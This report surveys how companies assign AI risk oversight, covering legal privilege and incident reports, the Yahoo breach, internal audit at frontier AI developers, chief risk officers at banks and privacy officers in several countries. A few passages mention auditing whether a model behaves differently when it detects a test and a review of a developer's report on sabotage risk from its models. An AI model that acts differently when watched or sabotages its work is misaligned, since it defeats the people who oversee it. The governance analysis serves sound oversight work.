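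### How lawyers change what a company writes down

American law lets companies keep some documents from the people who sue them. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and work-product immunity covers material prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Both can extend to outside experts whom a lawyer hires to help with the legal work. Companies therefore have a reason to let lawyers run the technical investigation after a cyberattack.

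Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how this affects investigations. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, and later sent participants a summary of the findings to check.

All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". When lawyers allowed a report, they edited it closely. One lawyer told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to describe a particular server as vulnerable.

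In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give its investigators' report to customers who were suing it, and many lawyers concluded that they could no longer count on privilege to protect such reports. One lawyer obtained written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the ruling and in at most a quarter afterwards. Lawyers especially disliked written recommendations. If investigators recommend nine improvements and the client makes three, the other six become evidence of negligence after the next attack. Some lawyers added that the recommendations were often boilerplate meant to sell further services, and that investigators could explain the important ones in a meeting.

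Some of the lawyers disagreed. One said that a missing report would look to a judge like a transparent effort to hide information, and others thought that spoken advice was not enough. Investigators complained that it was impractical to read out 7,000 network addresses that a company needs to block. They also said that staff leave and their successors have no record of what went wrong, and that IT managers find it harder to get money for a repair without proof for their superiors that an outside expert recommended it. Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when the company's security had been good, so worse security failures were less likely to be written up.

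Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They interviewed outside lawyers but no in-house general counsels, so the findings may not describe an ordinary legal department. Investigators earn money from writing reports and carrying out recommendations, so they have an interest in the argument too. But the lawyers described their own practice in some detail and had little reason to make it sound worse than it was.

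The findings about work done before an attack may matter more for AI, because most AI testing happens before anyone has sued. Privilege rarely covers this work. After a breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold its security audits from the two previous years. The court did not allow this, because the audits were ordinary business and lawyers' supervision did not make them privileged. Several lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they therefore tried to prevent assessments that made a client look bad, including ones with red "high-risk" labels.

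A general counsel who owned AI risk at the recruitment firm would have the same incentive. Measuring the gap between men and women every week would help the firm repair the model, but it would also give a rejected applicant's lawyer dated figures showing that the firm knew about the gap. Counsel could advise the firm to repair the model quickly or to measure less often.

The law can remove some of that choice by requiring a written record. One lawyer in the study said that the GDPR and American health privacy law often require companies to document what they found, so the firm writes a separate report for that. When the GDPR also requires an impact assessment, counsel can edit it but can't advise the firm to skip it. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest a broader reform that would keep material from an investigation confidential whether or not lawyers were involved, but require companies to disclose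 specific technical evidence about the attack.

### Yahoo's 2014 breach

Yahoo's lawyers failed mostly by not asking enough questions. In late 2014, hackers stole usernames, phone numbers, birth dates, encrypted passwords and security questions for hundreds of millions of accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that Yahoo's security team had learned of the intrusion within days. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2018), the SEC also found that senior managers and the legal department had received information about it. Yahoo told investors nothing for about two years, until the telecoms company Verizon was buying its main business. It didn't tell its auditors either (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *SEC Fines Yahoo $35 Million for Failure to Disclose 2014 Data Breach*, 2018).

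A committee of Yahoo's board investigated with an outside law firm and a forensic expert, and Yahoo published the conclusions in its annual filing for 2016. In late 2014, senior executives and the relevant lawyers knew that a hacker working for a foreign state had got into certain accounts. Yahoo notified 26 users whom the hacker had specifically targeted, consulted law enforcement and strengthened its security. By December, the security team also understood that the hacker had copied backup files of the user database, so the breach affected far more than 26 people. The committee could not establish how well anyone outside the security team understood this.

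It found that the legal team had "sufficient information to warrant substantial further inquiry in 2014" and had not pursued it far enough, though it did not conclude that anyone had intentionally suppressed information. As a result, nobody properly investigated the breach at the time, and the company did not get adequate advice about its legal and business risks. The full board also had not been adequately told how serious the breach was. The general counsel, Ronald Bell, resigned in March 2017 without a payoff, and the chief executive lost her 2016 bonus.

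Yahoo published these findings about itself while it faced lawsuits and several government investigations, so it had good reason to avoid the word "cover-up". But admitting that its lawyers should have asked more questions did not help it in court.

The Yahoo case suggests that informing the legal department is not enough. Yahoo's security staff did pass on information, which is more than Sullivan allowed at Uber, but no investigation followed. The lawyers may not have understood what a copied backup file meant, or they may have understood and preferred not to know more, since confirming the theft would have raised the question of whom to tell. The filing doesn't show which explanation is correct. Better technical training would help if the lawyers didn't understand, but if they were reluctant, someone needs the right to take the matter to the board. The board's reforms did include new rules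 for escalating incidents to directors.

### Whether lawyers understand the technology well enough

Lawyers often admit to the first problem. In the Lexology PRO survey, 72% of in-house legal professionals named AI and technology literacy as their biggest gap. One forensic investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues about dealing with a corporate lawyer who specialised in real estate and knew nothing about the security standards for payment cards. Others compared technical advice that passed through lawyers to a game of telephone.

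*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports the same complaint from people outside legal and compliance departments. It draws on interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, mainly in data analysis, IT and security, with some from marketing, product design and customer support. Ten described departments that did not communicate well, and compliance teams were often too far from daily operations to oversee AI effectively. Participants also admitted that their own departments saw compliance as paperwork and hoped someone else would do it.

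The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts. It included no compliance officers, who might have said that engineers withheld information or ignored requests. But the interviews suggest that moving AI risk to a more technical department would not solve the problem by itself. Participants said that testing for bias was usually informal and depended on individual interest. A senior data analyst described offering executives models with different trade-offs between profit and bias, and said that they chose mainly on profit. The analysts understood the bias but lacked the authority to insist on a fairer model.

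Technical staff also have gaps in their knowledge. Some participants complained that engineers build models without understanding how the company collected the data or how people will use the results. In the full report on the IAPP's 2024 survey, 49% of respondents cited poor understanding of AI as an obstacle, and the same share cited poor understanding of the compliance duties.

McCormack and colleagues conclude that IT and data staff should help design the checks that compliance departments use. Troester-Falk divides the work in more detail. Privacy staff could require a bias test before launch, for example, while data scientists choose the measurements and run the test. Security would handle attempts to trick or steal a model. Troester-Falk warns that privacy offices often take on technical work only because nobody else has claimed it, which may solve the immediate problem but weakens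 the office over time.

Privacy staff would still need to know enough about how models work to recognise a bad answer. Suppose a rejected applicant asks the recruitment firm to delete her data. The firm can easily delete her file, but if it used the file to train the ranking model, the model may retain information from it, and removing that information could require retraining. A lawyer who asks only whether the firm deleted the file would miss this, so they would also need to ask the engineers what deletion means for this model and how they can demonstrate it.

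Some of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed wanted a new role or department for this work, such as an AI equivalent of the DPO, and asked why the AI Act had not required one.

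## The case for a dedicated office with protected independence

Supporters of an AI equivalent of the DPO want its office to be separate from the security, legal and product departments. They can point to gaps in what each department covers. Security monitoring misses unfair rankings, for instance, and privacy staff have little to examine when a harm involves no personal data.

A department could hire people with the expertise it lacks, but it would often put its main task ahead of AI risk. A CISO who has one post to fill and would lose their job over a stolen customer database will probably hire someone to protect the database.

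Some risks also go unmanaged because no department deals with them. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) gives two possible reasons: nobody is responsible for the risk, or two teams each assume that the other is dealing with it. At the recruitment firm, the data scientists might expect compliance staff to ask for a bias test if the model needed one, while compliance staff believed that the data scientists always ran one.

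Whoever oversees AI risk also needs protection, because reporting that the firm's best-selling model treats women unfairly threatens colleagues' bonuses, and perhaps their own boss's. When Clark objected to the false agreement at Uber, he raised it with the man he reported to. A dedicated office would have its own budget and direct access to the board, and the executives whose products it checks could not dismiss its head.

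### Applying the three lines model to AI companies

In Schuett's version of the three lines model, the managers of individual AI products or research projects own the risks. One senior executive, such as the chief technology officer, has final responsibility, because splitting it between two could dilute it. The second line includes a chief risk officer (CRO), who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

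Schuett recommends that large technology companies widen the job of their existing risk team, which mostly worries about lawsuits and reputation, rather than create a new team for AI risk, because a separate team could blur who is responsible. He makes a similar recommendation for internal audit, where a few existing auditors could specialise in AI. Only companies without risk managers or auditors, which in 2022 seemed to include most AI research labs, would have to build these teams from scratch.

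This weakens the case for a dedicated office, but not the case for independence. A company whose internal auditors already report to the board has the most important protection, and may only need to train some of them in AI.

### Internal audit at frontier developers

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, looks more closely at the third line, internal audit. The boards of frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, are responsible for overseeing risk, but outside directors work part-time and learn most of what they know from the executives they oversee. In this scheme the chief risk officer (CRO) tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit advises it on how far to trust the CRO's methods.

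Suppose a developer's staff test a new model and conclude that it cannot help anyone build a weapon. Auditors would ask which abilities the staff did not test, and whether laboratory results predict how the model behaves in ordinary use. They would also ask who interpreted the results, since the people who built the model want to release it. Auditors with enough technical skill could check whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

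The auditors would also check whether the developer follows its safety framework, its published rules for testing for dangerous capabilities and deciding when to hold back a model. Holding back a model is very expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to decide that their safeguards are good enough. Auditors could sit in on the meetings, interview staff and read the documents. Schuett also suggests that an engineer whose manager threatens to fire them for raising a concern could go to the auditors, who could take the matter to the board. He admits that this is an unusual job for auditors.

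In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out the practical choices involved and distinguish three levels of audit.

| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | What this level misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Whether safety tests are valid and safeguards hold up under attack | Fast, because people keep finding ways round the safeguards | Someone stealing the weights |
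| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly | How dangerous the model is in the first place |
| Governance | Who can approve a release, what the board hears, whether the company keeps its own rules | Slowest | Controls that exist only on paper |

Governance audits cost less and disrupt staff less than other kinds of audit, so companies may be tempted to do only those. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. In 2017 it had documented procedures for managing risks and incidents, but its staff failed to fix known security flaws, and attackers exploited them.

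The choice of auditors involves a similar compromise. Employees know the company's systems and can examine secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may distrust a company that audits itself. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may also want to sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favour combining the two, with a chief audit executive employed by the company who decides what to examine and brings in outside specialists. The company's own auditors can handle the most sensitive material.

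Outsiders would then have to rely partly on what the company tells them. When METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. Auditors can judge from policies alone whether the rules are sensible, but they need interviews, incident records and logs to find out whether employees follow them.

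European rules already push developers some way in this direction. According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets companies choose who does the assessing.

### A licensed profession

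The protection could also come from outside the company. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes a licensed "AI Architect", who would have to sign off certain AI systems before a company could use them. A public body would set the qualifications and could bar people who broke its rules. Architects' duties to the public would come before their duties to their employers, and the law would protect them from dismissal for carrying out those duties.

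Architects would also carry insurance to compensate people harmed by their mistakes. NiFhaolain and colleagues counted 229 regulated professions in Ireland and found that 69 must have such insurance. All 69 affect people's health, safety or rights, and the researchers argue that AI does too. They suggest that governments begin by requiring an architect for the AI systems they buy.

A licence gives an employee a good reason to refuse an order, because obeying it could end their career. It also helps them find another job if they lose theirs, since other employers need licensed people too. But Sullivan and Clark were both lawyers, and professional rules did not prevent the cover-up at Uber. The proposal also makes the architect partly responsible for the decision to release a system, which is a problem for any office that checks AI.

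### The choice between a veto and advice

Suppose the recruitment firm sets up an AI risk office and lets it veto any model. In March the office tests a new ranking model, finds a small gap between men and women and allows the release. By September applicants are complaining, and the gap turns out to be much larger. Someone has to find out whether the March test was good enough, but the office would be investigating its own work, and admitting a mistake would damage its reputation.

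A veto also draws the office into negotiations. Product managers will ask what changes would satisfy it, and the office will suggest some, so by launch it may have partly designed the model. A veto still compromises the office's independence less than full control would, because an office that can only refuse never picks a model for the revenue it will bring. But the office shares responsibility for the consequences whenever it could have refused and didn't.

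An office that only advises can be much franker when it later reviews a model's release. However, a product manager with a sales target could disregard the office's advice and release the model anyway. The DPO is in roughly this position by design, to avoid the kind of conflict of interest at issue in *X-FAB*.

Several arrangements could give an adviser more influence without letting it make the decision. The simplest is a right to take a disagreement to the board, which can overrule or replace the chief executive. This works only if the directors believe the adviser and can withstand pressure from the executives. In 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because some directors felt he had withheld information from them. After protests inside and outside the company, some of those directors had to resign. Schuett thinks it is hard to tell what internal auditors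 would have changed, but independent evidence would at least have given the directors a stronger case.

The company could also require anyone who rejects the office's advice to write down why, as the Article 29 Working Party expects of companies that reject their DPO's advice. A manager may hesitate to sign a document saying that the firm released a model despite a known gap between men and women. The firm's lawyers may also dislike such documents and press the office to give its advice orally, so the rule would have to require both the advice and the reply to be in writing.

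A stronger option is to let the office hold up a release for, say, ten working days. The stop would end automatically unless the board extended it. The office would have to show only that the question deserved the board's attention, which is easier than showing that the model is unsafe. It would also be less invested in the outcome, because someone else would make the final decision.

Ten days is rarely enough for an investigation. Gomez and colleagues report that even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, while major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days. Waiting for such an audit before each release would take up between a third and a half of that interval. The office would therefore have to do most of its work well before the launch date, and use its power to stop a launch only for problems it had not anticipated.

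Finally, a company can divide the work between two offices. A risk office helps decide on releases, perhaps with a veto, and internal auditors who took no part in the decision later examine how well the risk office did. In the September investigation, the auditors would question the risk office as well as the product manager. This division follows the three lines model, and it deals with the conflict of interest better than the other remedies do. It costs more, and the separation can fail if people move between the offices. An auditor who helped design a safety test last year should not audit it now, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for staff who move.

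### The mixed mandate of federal chief AI officers

An office can also lose its independence by having to promote the thing it checks. American federal agencies, for example, have chief AI officers who are supposed to promote AI and remove barriers to its use, and also to oversee how their agencies manage its risks. The White House Office of Management and Budget set out their current role in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, which replaced a 2024 version.

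The two tasks can conflict when an agency wants an exception to a safeguard. The memorandum requires minimum safeguards, such as testing before use, for AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system, for example if the safeguard would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. An officer under pressure to speed up adoption may be quick to treat a slow test as such an obstacle.

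The officer must give written reasons for a waiver and report it to the Office of Management and Budget, so someone outside the agency can at least see a pattern of generous exceptions. An agency could reduce the problem further by having one official promote AI and another grant the waivers. BSI found that companies typically give their chief AI officer the job of speeding up adoption, and those companies could likewise have someone else grant exceptions.

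### Evidence from banks' chief risk officers

Banks have employed chief risk officers for decades to oversee the risks their lenders and traders take. The 2007–2008 financial crisis let researchers study whether having one made any difference.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) covers 372 American banks, using data on the banks from 2006 and on their shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008. It identifies the reporting line of the chief risk officer (CRO) at only 85 of them, mostly larger banks, whose shareholders lost 26% on average. Compared with banks where the CRO reported to neither the board nor the chief executive, returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the CRO reported to the board and about 28 points lower where the CRO reported to the chief executive, after adjusting for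 differences such as size and capital. Profits followed the same pattern.

The differences are very large, but they come from very few banks. The CRO reported to the board at seven of the 85 banks and to the chief executive at six, so one or two unusual banks could skew the result. Cautious banks may also be more likely to let the CRO report to the board, and that caution could explain their better returns. Aebi and colleagues had no reliable statistical way to rule this out.

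Some of their other results suggest that creating an office for show does not help. Banks with a CRO among their top executives had no better returns than banks without one. Banks with a board risk committee had worse returns unless the committee met often. Their estimates imply that a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to offset this, but the average committee met about four times.

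*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scored the strength of risk management every year at 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Four of the score's six components concerned the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the bank had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average.

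The researchers measured risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7%. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, the fall in the following year was between 5.4% and 13.2% smaller, depending on the method. That would reduce a typical 4.7% fall to about 4.1% to 4.4%, a modest but fairly consistent improvement. Banks with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans during it. They seemed at first to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but this difference faded once the researchers allowed more fully for bank size.

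Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in later years, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that some banks like risk and keep their risk managers weak. The link between strong risk management and smaller losses held when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, and when they used other methods meant to isolate the cause. They still considered it very difficult to separate the effect of risk managers from that of a bank's changing appetite for risk.

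The score does not include the CRO's reporting line, so it cannot confirm Aebi and colleagues' finding. In both studies, having a CRO was not enough. The crisis happened even though the share of Ellul and Yerramilli's banks with a CRO rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008.

Both studies also measured harm to the banks and their shareholders. A bank's directors already want to avoid a collapse in the share price, so they have reason to listen to a CRO who warns them of one. The recruitment firm's directors have less reason to care about applicants who never learn why they were rejected. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis and sometimes did worse, perhaps because those boards had pushed for risks that shareholders liked at the time. Access to the board is therefore likely to help most when an AI system's harm to outsiders would also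 cost the company money.

### Isolation, delay and careless product teams

Critics worry that dedicated offices become isolated. Product staff know which tests they skipped and which results surprised them, but a separate office may see only what they choose to show it and not realise anything is missing. The company can give the office a right to see data and attend meetings, much as the GDPR does for DPOs. It could also place the office's staff inside product teams while the office keeps control of their pay and promotion. But people who spend every day with a product team may start to share its attitude to risk, as critics of the three lines model say has happened to risk managers. Regular rotation would help, though it would sacrifice some expertise.

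Another complaint is that checking slows everything down. Schuett accepts that auditors who find a serious flaw in a safety test could delay a release by weeks or months, but points out that haste is expensive too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This argument gives a company a reason to wait when the public would notice a mistake, but much less reason when the victims are unlikely to find out.

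The most worrying objection to a dedicated office is that product teams will stop caring about risk once it is someone else's job. Schuett quotes one criticism of the three lines model, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The usual reply is to leave ownership with the product manager. If her bonus suffers when a ranking model proves unfair, she has a reason to look for problems before the office does. Giving the office a veto makes it harder to keep ownership with her, because she can say that the office approved the model.

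There is little evidence on whether product teams become careless. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk, only studies of internal audit. One of these surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited business units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The audits may have made those units safer or only made their managers feel safer.

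## Does the department change which risks get attention?

The arguments for the security department, the legal department and a dedicated office are all based on the assumption that people notice different risks depending on where they work. This is plausible, but if the effect is small, a company that moves AI risk from one department to another will still miss most of the same risks.

*Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) offers a theory of how such blind spots arise. In this theory, what a company does depends on which problems and possible solutions its decision-makers pay attention to. Their attention depends on the situation they are in, and on how the company's rules, resources and relationships bring particular people, problems and solutions together in its meetings, reports and procedures. The theory has become influential in research on how organisations set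 strategy, according to *Research Frontiers on the Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Joseph, 2024).

Suppose a rejected applicant writes to the recruitment firm to complain about its ranking. If she mentions a lawyer, the support staff will probably forward her letter to the legal department, where someone will ask whether she has a claim. If she says that a stranger seems to have logged in to her account, the letter will go to security. If she says only that she was better qualified than the man who got the job, she may get a polite standard reply, and nobody will count her letter alongside similar ones, even though everyone involved has done their job properly.

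A department influences which risks get attention through the information it receives, the terms it uses to describe problems and the results the company rewards its staff for. Security staff receive access logs, think in terms of incidents and do well when intruders fail. Lawyers receive complaints and contracts, think in terms of liability and do well when the company stays out of court.

But a department is only one of the things that direct attention. If the firm required its chief executive to see the rankings broken down by sex every month, she would see any gap between men and women, whichever department produced the figures. Ocasio's theory is therefore consistent with an officer's department making a large difference to what the officer notices. It is also consistent with seniority, access to the board and outside pressure mattering much more, in which case two officers of equal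 standing would notice much the same things in different departments.

### Privacy officers in five countries

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two professors at the University of California, Berkeley, have some of the best evidence on this question, although they collected it to study how national privacy rules affect companies. *Privacy in Europe* (2013) compares privacy officers in Germany, Spain and France with those they had already studied in the United States. They later added the United Kingdom, where privacy officers came from the lower levels of management. By then they had interviewed almost 100 officers, regulators and other privacy specialists.

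The first interviews lasted 90 to 135 minutes and were mostly in person. Bamberger and Mulligan also used questionnaires, studied organisation charts and internal procedures, and talked to managers and engineers who had to carry out the privacy policies. All three European countries were following the same 1995 EU directive, the GDPR's predecessor, so differences between them could not come from the basic European rules.

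In Spain, privacy work was mostly in the legal and audit divisions. All but one of the officers had some kind of legal title, and many worked on privacy only part of the time. Two were senior executives, and the rest were directors or managers, apart from one more junior employee. They had little contact with the board, which usually heard about privacy from the general counsel, if at all.

These officers described privacy mainly as a matter of following rules. One company's dashboard matched its business processes to the articles of Spanish data protection law and scored its compliance at 82%. The officer regarded the remaining 18% as a risk the company had accepted. Managers could see from the score how far the company was from full compliance, but not which gaps would hurt anyone.

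An officer at another company gave a clearer example of an overlooked risk. The business side was worried about storing European customers' data abroad, and it considered the problem solved when it learned that there would be a data centre in Europe. But engineers in India, Egypt, Chile and the United States could still get into the system and read the data. The officer blamed the habit of asking only whether the company had met the legal requirement.

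The German data protection officers ranged from vice president to senior executive, and all had regular contact with the board. One gave every board member and business leader, about 70 people worldwide, an hour of personal training. Another described a board discussion about whether to give customers outside Europe the same protection as Europeans, which the law did not require. Some directors thought this could harm the business. The chief executive asked how the company could explain treating someone's data less seriously because they happened to live in Nigeria and not Austria. A lawyer several levels below the board could have raised the same point, but probably not with the people who could act on it.

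The German officers also had more help. Between four and 17 people reported directly to each of them, and up to 300 more worked on privacy inside business units. One officer remembered writing 15 guidelines in one day at the start of the job. They had "absolutely no effect", because the officer had nobody to help put them into practice. At another company, the privacy staff had made their approval part of the procedure for funding new software, so no project got money without it.

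In France, companies had traditionally given privacy to junior lawyers or to compliance staff under the general counsel, and these employees dealt with the detailed requirements of the national regulator, the CNIL. More than half of the officers in the study worked on privacy part-time. One explained that the officer always heard about expensive projects, but that cheaper ones could do serious damage without the officer knowing about them. A company that reviews AI systems when it approves their budgets could have the same problem, because an employee can rewrite a chatbot's instructions, and so change what it tells customers, at almost no cost.

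The American officers were part of senior management. The law was patchy, and they thought more about what customers would expect than about legal requirements. They followed what regulators, campaigners and other companies were saying, and adjusted their companies' policies when expectations changed. One had a staff of 20 and directed another 300 people in the business units.

The officers' own estimates of their working time show some of the same differences.

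| Country | Position | How officers said they spent their time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | Mostly legal and audit, less senior, little contact with the board | 10–50% of their privacy work on compliance and another 10–50% on legal affairs |
| Germany | Senior, with regular contact with the board | 5–40% on compliance, 10–30% on legal affairs, 5–30% on business development and 5–30% on government affairs |
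| France | Varied, with few full-time staff | More than half worked on privacy part-time, some for as little as 15–20% of their hours |
| United States | Senior management, often among the top executives | About half with people outside the company, including government, campaigners and other privacy officers |

### Whether the department explains the difference

The figures on working time are weak evidence that giving privacy to lawyers led Spanish companies to see it as a legal problem, because the German and Spanish ranges overlap so much. A German officer at the top of both ranges would spend 70% of the time on compliance and legal affairs, while a Spanish officer at the bottom would spend only 20%. The Spanish percentages are also shares of the officers' privacy work, which was often only part of their job.

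Reporting lines don't explain much either. Some Spanish officers reported to a senior lawyer and others to an executive at vice-president level or above, which Bamberger and Mulligan describe as fairly similar to Germany and the United States. But the Spanish officers had lower rank and less access to the board, which may explain any difference between what they and the German officers paid attention to.

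There is even some evidence that the department made little difference. Some officers worked under the company's legal department and others worked independently of it, yet officers in the same country gave similar accounts of what privacy meant and how companies should manage it. The Americans' accounts were "strikingly uniform". If legal departments always reduced privacy to rules, the Americans who worked in them should have sounded more like the Spaniards.

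Spain had exceptions too, mostly at technology companies. One chief executive gave the privacy officer, who also handled legal work, the title of chief privacy officer and a place in the senior management team. The officer said this showed the rest of the company that privacy mattered. Another officer started going to technical meetings and realised how many important details had gone unnoticed. Both could keep their legal focus, but they needed to be present when engineers and managers discussed a product.

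The French results point the other way. At least three French officers who had come from IT or the company's main operations worked much more like the German officers than like the other French ones. They knew the staff, understood what each unit did and were closely involved in the company's main decisions. This would make sense if an officer's background affected which problems they saw. But all three worked at companies that had recently created or overhauled their privacy function. A company that starts to take privacy seriously may both choose an officer who knows the business and give that officer more influence, so the interviews can't separate the effect of the officer's background from the effect of the company's commitment.

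How a company sees a risk may also influence which department it puts in charge. Spain's regulator enforced a long list of detailed requirements with large fines, so companies had good reason to hire lawyers to keep up. German law left more for companies to work out. One officer in Spain who compared the two countries' security provisions said the German ones amounted to about ten bullet points. Yet German customers asked much more searching questions about security, while Spanish customers often just wanted a promise to comply. If this explanation is right, putting privacy in another department would have changed little while the regulator kept asking for the same forms.

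German privacy officers also had allies that most officers elsewhere lacked. Works councils could block systems that monitored employees, and employees' representatives sat on company boards. A privacy officer might find that the works council had already objected to such a system. The councils made directors pay attention to employees' data, whichever department the privacy officer belonged to.

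The officers did not think the law requiring their appointment had made them strong. Mulligan and Bamberger report in *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* that the German role had reached its full strength only in recent years, although the requirement and the officers' legal protections were much older. One officer in the earlier study guessed that more than half of German companies had not appointed an officer as the law required. The likely penalty was about €10,000, and, as the officer put it, "who cares?" The officers attributed their later strength to higher fines, laws that made companies disclose data breaches, and the bad publicity that followed, which works councils and consumer groups could use to put pressure on companies.

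In 2010 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, publicly reprimanded Acadomia, a private tutoring company, and the press discussed the case widely. One officer raised the danger to their company's reputation with the chief executive, who paid for automatic audits and for warnings that popped up when employees typed in comment fields. The publicity got the chief executive's attention without a reorganisation.

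Attention to privacy in the United States also grew without a general privacy law. A 1994 study of seven American companies found that executives rarely considered privacy and left it to middle managers who lacked expertise. By 2012 many companies had a senior privacy officer. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the change partly to the FTC, which began to take up privacy in the mid-1990s, and partly to breach disclosure laws in 45 states, campaigners, the press and the growth of privacy as a profession. So much else changed over those years that nobody can say how much the new officers contributed.

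### How far the interviews can be trusted

In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan based their account of American companies on chief privacy officers whose peers had named them as industry leaders. This is a sensible way to learn what good practice looks like, but it provides little evidence about the average company. It could also exaggerate the importance of seniority, since a powerful officer at a large company is more likely to be well known than an equally careful one with a modest title.

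The samples were also small, and Bamberger and Mulligan warn that they had too few Spanish companies to generalise. Most of the evidence is the officers' own account of their work, and an officer who has just obtained a larger budget has a reason to say that it improved privacy. The organisation charts help to check who reported to whom, but not whether anyone listened to the officers.

The study did not measure how well any company protected privacy, which is the bigger gap in its evidence on which risks companies notice. A better test would give comparable companies the same set of hidden problems, such as an unfair ranking, an exposed database and a misleading consent form, and record which ones each privacy office found. Researchers could then compare offices in different departments while allowing for their staff and seniority. Without such evidence, we can't rule out that Spanish lawyers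 found as many problems as German officers but described them in more legal terms.

Bamberger and Mulligan do have one example of a company changing its behaviour. In an interview with Solove, an American professor of privacy law, they recalled that in 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison as a result. Several years later, Yahoo went to a secret court to fight the US National Security Agency's demand for customer data. The law had not changed, but by then Yahoo had given its privacy and law enforcement staff more power and money and set up a programme on business and human rights.

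This suggests that an office with the right task and enough support can make a company notice a risk it once ignored. But the first case had also led to lawsuits and a congressional hearing at which politicians called Yahoo's leaders moral "pygmies". That alone could have made executives more careful about government demands. The improvement also did not extend to every risk, as Yahoo's lawyers failed to properly investigate the 2014 theft of its user database.

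The interviews suggest that a company pays attention to a risk when someone senior is responsible for raising it, that person hears about projects early, and people outside the company will punish a failure. The department seems unlikely to matter most, but it probably still influences which problems staff spot first. For example, the people involved at the Spanish company that hoped a European data centre would be the solution were trying to solve the problem but misunderstood what it was.

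It has also become harder to say which department an office belongs to. When IAPP (2022) surveyed more than 700 of its members, over half said their organisation's privacy office was spread across more than one line of the three lines model, and 37% said it was spread across all three. The survey found no ideal place for a privacy office. The following year, IAPP (2023) found that 78% of respondents' most senior privacy leaders were in the top five levels of the organisation. A company with a senior officer and privacy staff in several units may be less likely to miss risks that any one department would overlook, as long as someone combines what the units find.

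### What reached the engineers

Even a senior officer close to the board does not write the software. In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) asked whether the ideas that Bamberger and Mulligan had heard from chief privacy officers were reaching the people who write it. Waldman, an American law professor, observed some product development and interviewed engineers, programmers and lawyers at large technology companies, app makers and start-ups, and at law firms that wrote privacy notices for clients.

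The engineers had a much narrower idea of privacy than the officers did. Many thought that protecting privacy meant telling users what the company did with their data. Many also treated privacy as another word for encryption, so they focused on security instead of what users would want. Few of the engineers could remember meeting a lawyer or privacy specialist one-on-one to discuss their work, though some had attended short group sessions on security. Teams made up only of engineers also tended to miss how their designs would affect users.

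If an app records its users' location every minute, an engineer who equates privacy with encryption will make sure that nobody can intercept the data, while one who equates it with notice will check that the privacy policy mentions the tracking. Both can finish their work without asking whether the app needs the data at all, which an officer concerned with customers' expectations would probably ask first.

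Waldman argues that products reflect engineers' idea of privacy, because engineers make the design decisions. His examples are Snapchat, the first version of *Pokémon Go* and Uber's app, which could identify a phone even after its owner had deleted the app. A chief privacy officer can publish an excellent policy and still have no influence over a choice that an engineer never thinks of as a privacy decision.

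The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out the best privacy officers, while some of Waldman's interviewees worked at start-ups that may not have had one. Waldman also described his results as preliminary, and he too relied partly on what people remembered. An engineer may forget a meeting that the privacy officer considers important, but a meeting the engineer forgot is unlikely to have changed many designs.

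Besides the department, Waldman blames vague ideas of what privacy is, weak American law, companies that keep their specialists apart, and design teams whose members are too alike. He also found that companies that had faced strong intervention from regulators were better at making privacy part of design. This agrees with what the German officers said about fines and publicity, and his evidence comes from people in quite different jobs.

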